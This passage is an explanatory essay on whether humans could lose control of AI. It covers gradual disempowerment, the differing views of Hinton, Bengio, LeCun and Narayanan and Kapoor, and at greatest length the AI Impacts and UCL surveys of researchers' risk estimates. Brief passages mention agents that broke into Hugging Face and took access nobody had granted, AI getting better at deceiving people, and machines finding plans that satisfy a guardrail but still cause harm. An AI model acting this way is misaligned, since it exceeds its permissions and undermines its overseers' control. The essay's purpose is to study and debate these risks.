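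But a general strike, which would once have stopped the factories and emptied the treasury, now costs the government at most 18% of its revenue. The government, meanwhile, can take away most of a household's income by changing one law. Suppose it then automates the police and the army, because machines are cheaper and neighbouring countries are doing the same. No soldiers or police officers are left to refuse an order. Elections may continue, but a government that ignores the result or lets benefits fall behind the price of food has much less to fear. All of this can happen without a machine rebelling or an official planning it.

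Kulveit and colleagues call the earlier stage relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have less and less influence. They compare it with the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which now produce more elaborate art than ever but remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

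Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters could stop this, even if they saw it coming, because the same forces act on every institution at once. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying. The remedies can also backfire. Benefits replace lost wages, for example, but they leave people more dependent on the state just as the state needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough.

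*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a different gradual route, in which small disruptions weaken society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. In the invented country, there may never be such an event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and notes that they assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could bring down governments or lead to strict limits on AI well before the tax base matched the right-hand column of the table.

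The oil comparison is also inconclusive. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. Many countries would also have strong institutions before advanced AI arrived. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as teachers, police officers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed people for almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no society has ever been in that position. Their account of the incentives is plausible, but nobody yet knows how strong those incentives will be.

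### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. In 2023 both began to warn that humans might lose control of the technology.

Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely. He told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed it. He changed his mind partly because, while looking for ways to run neural networks on more brain-like hardware, he came to suspect that digital computers have an advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of one model can each train on different material and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their internal connections, whereas people have to explain things to one another in words.

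Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had known the arguments about loss of control for years but assumed the danger was far off. He changed his mind in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

Both men changed their minds mainly about how fast AI was improving and how far it could go. That is relevant to the fourth step of the sudden route, but it is little evidence about whether an AI's aims would be dangerous. Some critics explain warnings from AI companies as marketing. These two men's change of mind is hard to dismiss that way, because Hinton had given up his job at one of those companies and both were casting doubt on the work that had made them famous.

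Since then they have worked more on possible solutions. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that trying to keep AI submissive would not work, because it would be much smarter than people and would find ways around them. He proposed giving it something like maternal instincts, because the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He does not know how to do this technically. That December he told CNN he was probably more worried than two years earlier, because AI had improved faster than he expected at reasoning and deceiving people. In January 2026 he told the BBC that it made him very sad to have spent his life on something that was so dangerous and that people weren't taking seriously enough.

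In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had grown considerably over the past year because of work at his new research organisation on AI that makes predictions without having goals of its own. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Its second edition, published that February, says that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

### LeCun's controllable machines

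Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, disagrees. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025 and then founded his own company. He sees no reason why a clever machine would want power. He argues that humans want it because they evolved in groups where status mattered, and that designers don't need to build that desire into machines.

LeCun also proposes a design he calls objective-driven AI. The machine uses a model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions. A person gives it an objective, and it searches for the actions that would best achieve the objective. Its designers also build in guardrails, which are fixed conditions that every plan must satisfy. A household robot with a knife might have a rule against moving its arm quickly when people are nearby. The machine can't choose to ignore the rules, because it can only act on plans that satisfy them. He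 expects engineers to get such rules right by testing and refining them, as they did with jet engines, which became very safe without anyone first proving that they would be.

People who think humans could lose control have an answer to each part of this objection. They argue that the second step of the sudden route requires only a practical reason to keep running, not an instinct for power. A machine whose only goal is to make paper clips has such a reason, just as a traveller with no love of money still has a reason to carry some.

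The guardrails have Wiener's old problem, because somebody has to express "don't harm people" in a form the machine can check against its predictions. If the rule covers fast arm movements but not blocking a fire exit, for example, a machine that searches very hard for good plans may find one that obeys the rule and still hurts someone. Better rules would help, but nobody knows whether they would keep preventing harm as machines get better at searching.

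The comparison with jet engines works only if people survive the failures and can learn from them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, because by definition there is no recovery. LeCun could fairly reply that smaller failures would come first, and the incidents of 2026 may be such failures. The main disagreement is over whether engineers can fix the causes before the failures get bigger.

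LeCun thinks large language models, which produce text piece by piece, can't be made reliably controllable, but he has long expected them to be a dead end and therefore not very dangerous. In 2024 he said that people should have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before worrying about controlling superintelligence. Language models have since become far better at mathematics and programming than his remark would suggest. If they keep improving, his doubts about controlling them become a reason to worry, even if his own design is perfectly safe.

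LeCun and Hinton disagree less than they appear to in public. When Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years, that designers should build obedience to humans and empathy into the machine. They differ over how hard that is, and the question will remain a matter of opinion until such a machine exists and is capable enough to test these guardrails properly.

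### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as either a grand achievement or a grand threat. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they object that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI almost as a separate species. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

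Their case rests on the difference between what AI can do and what people let it do. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. They expect hospitals, courts and banks to be slow to rely on AI for similar reasons, and regulation to slow them further. This would give people time to use ordinary controls, such as audits, limited permissions and human approval for important actions. They find the paper-clip machine unconvincing because they think nobody would put a system in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable at smaller tasks.

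An interviewer for Persuasion (2026) suggested to Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity sounds pretty abnormal, even if it takes decades. Narayanan answered that individuals, businesses and policymakers should all take AI seriously. The exchange shows that the label "normal" matters less than the timing and the claim about control.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay may be popular because people would like it to be true. They may well, but that is no argument against it. Alexander makes a more substantial point in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker, a psychologist, had objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and that at some point the models will pass humans. Narayanan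 and Kapoor could accept all of that and still ask how a more intelligent system would get power that people had not given it.

One possible answer is that competition will make companies hand over decisions sooner than is wise, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Another is that AI developers can use AI to build better AI without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they are close to systems that improve themselves without human input. A third is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had granted them.

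Some of this can be measured. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. If both figures stayed low for years while AI grew much more capable, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A rapid rise, particularly in companies that had promised to keep humans in charge, would be evidence against it.

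Narayanan and Kapoor say it is difficult to find a compromise between their own view and that of "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligent AI exterminates humanity by the mid-2030s. Someone who expects superintelligence may want only a few closely guarded organisations to have the most powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor think that would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

### Who is qualified to predict extinction?

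In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people who forecast extinction draw on no special knowledge. Others made similar points that month. Vermeer said such predictions are better understood as "prophecies" than as expert forecasts, because each relies on critical assumptions that nobody can test. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called the percentages given for extinction "absolutely unscientific". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objected that putting a number on an otherwise wild claim gives it authority.

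The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, says most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields that study its possible causes, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Training language models, for example, gives a person no particular insight into how epidemics spread. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI carries many real risks.

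This criticism is right about extinction, which depends partly on questions for biologists, such as how hard it is to make a virus. It is weaker for loss of control. Whether a model hides its reasoning, works around its restrictions or accepts correction is a question about AI, not biology, and the people who train and test models know more about it than almost anyone.

The lack of a sound method for estimating the risk doesn't make the risk small. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from such dangers, which is also a forecast. If nobody knows enough to justify an estimate of 10%, the same is true of an estimate near zero.

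## Surveys that ask researchers for probabilities

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers for probability estimates four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Scientific American, the headlines when the 2023 results came out were all versions of the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

The 5% in the headlines was the median answer, but the question also covered disempowerment, and another version of it got a median of 10%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against misreading the figure to mean that one machine learning researcher in twenty expects a catastrophe, which would be much less alarming than what respondents said.

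### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

The team invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. In 2022 it invited only a random half of the authors, because another survey was using the other half. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

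For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. They first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another, to test whether payment would help. The first group was much more likely to reply, so they offered everyone $50 for the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". After at least four reminders, 15% had taken part.

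No respondent saw every question. The team estimated dates for 39 tasks by asking each person about four of them. It also wrote several versions of important questions and gave each version to a random group. Random groups should hold similar opinions, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

The wording of the question greatly affected the predicted dates. Some respondents estimated the number of years until AI would have a 50% chance of reaching high-level machine intelligence, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others estimated the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 40 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years.

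The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations was even larger. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Since jobs are largely made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ by 69 years, and they also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as a framing effect. Quoting only one of the dates can therefore make the same researchers seem to expect full automation decades earlier or later.

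### Optimists who also see a chance of catastrophe

In 2023 the team asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The best was "extremely good", with people's lives quickly getting much better as an example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with extinction as an example.

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 33%) therefore expected AI to turn out well and also saw a real possibility of disaster. Ben, the invented engineer who is proud of his models and thinks a later one may escape control, might belong to this group, although the question was about outcomes, not pride. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely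 good outcome a chance of at least 5%.

Across all respondents, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Thirty-eight percent put the probability at 10% or more, and one in ten put it at 25% or more.

"Extremely bad" is vague, so the team also gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues asked what probability people put on one of these causing that outcome:

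| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", but "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Only the second version mentions loss of control. Extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the group that saw the second version gave higher answers, and the same happened in 2022. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance with so many respondents.

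A likely explanation is that people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than the broader event that includes it, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. An earthquake that causes a flood can't be more likely than a flood, but it may feel more likely because it is easier to picture. If that happened here, the 10% median partly reflects how easy it is to picture losing control.

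The answers are also hard to reconcile with the five-outcome question, on which the mean for an extremely bad outcome was only 9%. One reader of *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the answers could be consistent if some respondents think severe disempowerment would be good. Sutton might hold that view, but people who welcome a successor seem too rare to explain much of the gap. The question format probably explains more of it, since people had to weigh disaster against four other outcomes in one question and gave a single number in the other.

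Respondents also judged parts of the argument for a sudden loss of control. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that Good's idea of an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, but only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence. Of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one the median respondent considered less likely than not. However, 54% thought the problem Stuart Russell warned about, that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want, was very important or among the most important in the field.

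Respondents were also concerned about risks other than extinction. Among eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Yet 55% of those asked believed that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher can evidently give catastrophe a 5% chance and still think much of the public alarm is misguided.

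They were also divided over speed. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose faster progress, and the rest chose the current pace. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The questions differed, so the two results don't measure a trend, although the events of 2026 may well have changed some minds.

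### What changed between 2016 and 2024

The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Their median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and was still 10% in 2023.

Changes at the extremes may not show up in a median. AI Impacts plotted every answer and found that the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The mean probability of such an outcome then fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Between those two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Hinton and Bengio issued their warnings, so respondents do not seem to have simply repeated the news. Answers to the extinction questions did not fall similarly.

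AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The median probability given for extinction or severe disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18%. The figures come from 1,489 answers, or 94% of all respondents, so they probably combine several versions of the question. Combining all three versions from 2023 in the same way gives a median of 5% and a mean of about 16.6%.

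The median doubled, but the mean hardly changed. Many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median tends to jump from one to the other. About 47% of the combined answers in 2023 were already 10% or higher, and the median would have doubled that year if another four respondents in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%. The response rate also fell to about 10% in 2024, which increases the risk of non-response bias.

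### Do the worried reply more often?

Dietterich, who refused to take part, has a point that some questions are slanted. Before asking about an intelligence explosion or Russell's problem, the team summarised the case for worrying and gave no case against. The questions whose results made headlines are more neutral. The five-outcome question offers as many good outcomes as bad ones, although it requires people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which may irritate researchers who doubt it. Respondents can also answer the extinction question with a zero.

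Grace answers her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. She also says hardly anybody left in protest after starting, since about 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if everyone who left or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried, the overall median would still be 5%.

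That leaves the 492 people who looked at the questions in 2023 and answered none of them. Suppose all of them left for Dietterich's reason and would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%. Of the 2,704 people who answered that question, 58%, or about 1,563, gave at least 5%. Adding the 492 sceptics brings the total to 3,196 and lowers that share to 49%. Even under this extreme assumption, the median would fall only slightly below 5%.

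A much larger group, about 15,200 people, had working email addresses but never opened the survey. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 200 think the risk is at least 10%. If 30% of those 200 and 10% of the other 800 reply, the respondents are 60 worried researchers and 80 others. The response rate is 14%, and 43% of respondents see a risk of at least 10%, compared with 20% of the whole group.

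So bias of this kind could produce numbers much like the published ones. Grace has several reasons for thinking it didn't, one of which is that the invitation was vague. Some people would still have recognised her name or followed the links to earlier surveys. But in 2022 she sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for warning about extinction. She saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she admits this was not a careful experiment.

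Her best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Someone who chose "a little" might have heard the topic discussed a few times. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about extinction, and their median probability for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the subject.

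This makes it very unlikely that committed safety researchers produced the 5% median, but it doesn't rule out a subtler bias, such as cheerful people being more likely to ignore a survey about the future. Many respondents had hardly thought about the question, which makes the median weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%.

Other differences between respondents and non-respondents may have biased the estimates in different directions. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about samples of both groups and found that researchers in industry, women and people with at least 1,000 citations were all less likely to respond. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of each group. People in Asia were also slightly less likely to take part. Respondents who had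 graduated there gave a median probability of 10% for extinction, compared with 5% for graduates from Europe and North America, so including more of them would have raised the estimates.

In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they were not taking part. It sent tens of thousands of invitations, but only twelve people gave a reason. Two of them wanted to prevent possible consequences of the research, such as campaigns to slow down AI or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Dietterich is evidently not alone, but twelve answers are too few to tell how many others agree with him.

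Another possible concern is that the survey's 2023 funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support work on risks from AI. Grace says that funding for this kind of survey is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money was paid to respondents to reduce bias. The team has published its full list of questions and the anonymised data, so readers can judge the survey for themselves.

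### Guesses without a model

Khlaaf's objection in Scripps News, that nobody can test predictions of extinction, would apply even to a perfectly representative survey. AI researchers also have no special training in forecasting.

Grace replies that even if every estimate in the survey is poor, the survey still disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. She also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that decides whether to regulate AI is already betting on some view of the future.

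The first reply is convincing because it uses the answers as evidence about researchers rather than about AI. The second shows that governments need estimates, but not that these are good ones. Grace herself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

Another worry is that people who say 5% mean something far smaller. In a separate study, college graduates read examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated existential risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way, a difference that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

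Grace doubts that this happened in her survey. Somebody who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. She knows of only one study that found the effect, and it did not involve AI researchers. These points address rounding, but if a few examples can change an answer by a factor of a million, some people may have no settled estimate, in which case neither number is what they really think.

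Nobody can check an estimate of extinction against the outcome, but AI has already solved the kind of mathematical problem that would take 27 years according to the combined forecast. One early success doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because it included some chance of that, but it is a reason not to rely on the dates. Respondents who underestimated the pace of progress may also have misjudged the risks, in either direction.

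It is also unclear which outcome respondents had in mind. The extinction question covers both everyone dying and humanity permanently losing its power, and Grace says that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. She has noticed AI researchers expressing more concern about other outcomes, and some respondents wrote about them in their comments. A question that includes disempowerment is more useful for studying it than one about extinction alone, but the answers cannot be separated into a probability for each outcome.

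### Why other groups give other numbers

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom conducted an early survey of expert opinion in 2012–13, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Some people at the time regarded superintelligence as a serious danger within decades and others dismissed it as science fiction, and Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how opinions were distributed. Their median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts' combined forecast was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so after ten years of rapid progress the expected date was again close to the one Müller and Bostrom had found.

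The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* sampled NeurIPS and ICML authors, as AI Impacts had, and about 20% responded. Its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that the questions were similar but not identical. Two competent surveys of almost the same population could therefore plausibly differ by three percentage points.

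The gaps between groups are much wider. Specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, answered a similar question. The last row below covers the 59 who agreed to make their answers public.

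| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | not given |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | not given |
| 15 general experts on existential risk | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 4.75% | not given |
| 655 AI authors | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
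| 59 safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Only the last two rows count disempowerment without extinction, so they can't be compared directly with the first three. Everyone in the tournament gave a probability for the same outcome, but the AI specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Individual estimates varied far more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of specialists' and superforecasters' estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

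The AI authors and the safety leaders answered nearly the same question, but the leaders' median was five times higher. Some of the gap may be due to timing, since AI improved a great deal between October 2023 and February 2026. Selection probably explains much of the rest, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to go into safety work.

Selection alone can create a gap this large. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 100 think the risk is 30% and 900 think it is 3%. Fifty of the first group and 18 of the second go into safety work. A survey of those 68 would find a median of 30%, and a survey of all 1,000 would find a median of 3%, even though nobody has learned anything new or changed their mind.

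But the same result could also arise if all 1,000 started at 3% and the few who studied the subject closely found good reasons to raise their estimate to 30%. The safety leaders would then be the people most worth listening to. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which of these happened. The difference between AI Impacts' respondents who had thought a lot about the question (9%) and those who had not (5%) is consistent with both explanations, as Grace and colleagues recognise.

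Interest in the topic can raise estimates further. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who chose to attend an event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on nearly the same question before the event began.

AI authors are also a selected group, since people who thought the technology would never matter much had less reason to enter the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys may therefore include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. This could affect both views of advanced AI, because someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has more reason to be proud of it and to fear it. In another of the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, the median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century", but this forecast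 doesn't cover whether people will welcome those effects.

Superforecasters earned that name by making accurate predictions, which is better evidence of forecasting skill than a job title. But most questions that can be scored are settled within a few years, and it is not clear that skill at those carries over to predictions about 2100. The institute is trying to address this by collecting specific predictions about AI from experts, forecasters and the public and measuring their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Everyone could agree on whether that had happened, but the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not count, because people could lose their influence without anybody dying.

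## Surveys that ask researchers about benefits, harms and worries

A survey that collects only probabilities doesn't show how much researchers worry. Someone who gives human extinction a 5% chance may worry about it every day or hardly think about it. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers about benefits, harms and worries instead. They object to requests for probabilities, such as those in the AI Impacts surveys, because these treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and show little of their uncertainty.

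### How UCL found its respondents

The team began with 43,325 articles that researchers had posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories related to AI. These articles had 165,226 different authors. In June 2024 the team emailed a random 99,516 of them, offered no payment, and sent two reminders over the next month. The numbers then shrank at each stage:

- 7,595 people started the questionnaire, or 7.6% of those invited.
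- 5,318 people finished it (5.3%).
- 4,260 people had both finished it and ticked "yes" on the consent form, so the team analysed their answers (4.3%).

AI Impacts, which paid its respondents, got a 15% response rate in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues expect some self-selection among their respondents, but its direction is hard to guess. An email from a department of science and technology studies might appeal to researchers who care about AI's effects on society. They could be more critical of AI than their colleagues, or just more interested in jobs and misinformation than in extinction.

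The respondents worked in at least 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. The questionnaire was available only in English, which probably kept some Chinese researchers from taking part. About 81% of respondents were men, and three quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

The first results came out in March 2025 in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices*, and the paper on researchers' worries followed a year later. Both use the survey answers from the summer of 2024.

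### Researchers and the public disagree mostly about benefits

In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks or balance them, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

The 87% combines the 54% of researchers who saw more benefits than risks with the 33% who saw an even balance (Tech Brew, 2025). Someone in the second group might expect AI to do a little good and a little harm, or an enormous amount of both. The 87% is therefore the share who don't think the risks are greater, and only about half of the sample gave a clearly optimistic answer.

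The gap between researchers and the public is still wide. When asked how AI could improve people's lives, less than 1% of the researchers said they didn't think it could, compared with 36% of the public. The comparison is rough, since the researchers came from all over the world and answered a year later than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest on any major issue.

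The public and the researchers agreed much more about harms. Both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime from a list. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was people spending less time with each other.

The researchers approved of AI but not of the companies that sell it. A majority thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. Only one in four would let AI companies train their models on any publicly available text or images. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for those systems' effects.

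None of these surveys measures pride directly. A researcher may think AI does more good than harm without seeing it as one of the great achievements of science, much as most people think of refrigeration.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and received 3,718 answers. They tried sorting these with topic-modelling software, but the results were not useful, so they sorted them by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, and after discussion the team settled on 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

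These were some of the most common categories, followed by those closest to a loss of control:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
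| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk accounts for about 126 of the 3,718 answers, or 3%. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and worry mainly about how people use it. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team's main coder, calls the result a corrective to media hype, but adds that the 3% leaves out a larger group who worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

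Between 4.0% and 12.0% of people had at least one of the worries in the last five rows of the table. The lower limit is the share in the largest category. The upper limit is the sum of all five, which counts an answer twice if it went into two categories.

Another set of categories gives a rough idea of how much double counting there was. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of them, so the overlap was only about two percentage points. If the control categories overlapped in similar proportion, about 11% of respondents gave an answer that fell into at least one of them. Their overlap may well have been larger, since an answer such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" fits more than one category.

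Some of these answers also have little to do with losing control. One respondent in the "advanced AI" category wrote only that AGI was the most interesting worry. But the total leaves out a category called "human in the loop" (1.9%), whose example is about people delegating important decisions to AI on a large scale. That is close to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Including it would raise the maximum to 13.9%.

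The order of the categories therefore depends partly on how finely the team divided them. If all the worries about losing control of AI were combined into one category, it might come close to malicious use at the top of the table. But if all the worries about how people use AI were also combined, that category would be about twice as large as the one for control. With either way of counting, researchers worry more about how people use AI than about losing control of it, but it is less clear that only a tiny minority worries about losing control.

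People in industry were no more likely than academics to name existential risk, according to Karanam. They worried more often about hype (7%, against 4% in universities and research organisations) and were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. "Industry" here can include banks and carmakers as well as frontier laboratories, so these results are weak evidence about the people who train the largest models.

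### How 3.4% and 5% can both be right

Headlines based on the AI Impacts surveys suggest that researchers fear extinction, while UCL's figure suggests that hardly any do. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can assign some probability to extinction and still name something else as their main worry.

Take two invented researchers, Mei and Tom. Both think there is a 90% chance that AI-generated lies will badly damage an election within ten years, and a 5% chance that humans will permanently lose control of their future. They differ only in how bad they think the second outcome would be. Mei considers it ten times as bad as a damaged election and Tom considers it a hundred times as bad. If each multiplies the chance by the harm, with a damaged election counting as 1, they get:

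| | Damaged election | Loss of control | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | Misinformation |
| Tom | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | Loss of control |

If 966 of 1,000 researchers thought like Mei and 34 like Tom, AI Impacts would report that the median researcher gives disempowerment a 5% chance, and UCL would report that 3.4% name it as their main worry. Both reports would be accurate. If the proportions were reversed, UCL's figure would rise to 96.6%, but AI Impacts' median would still be 5%.

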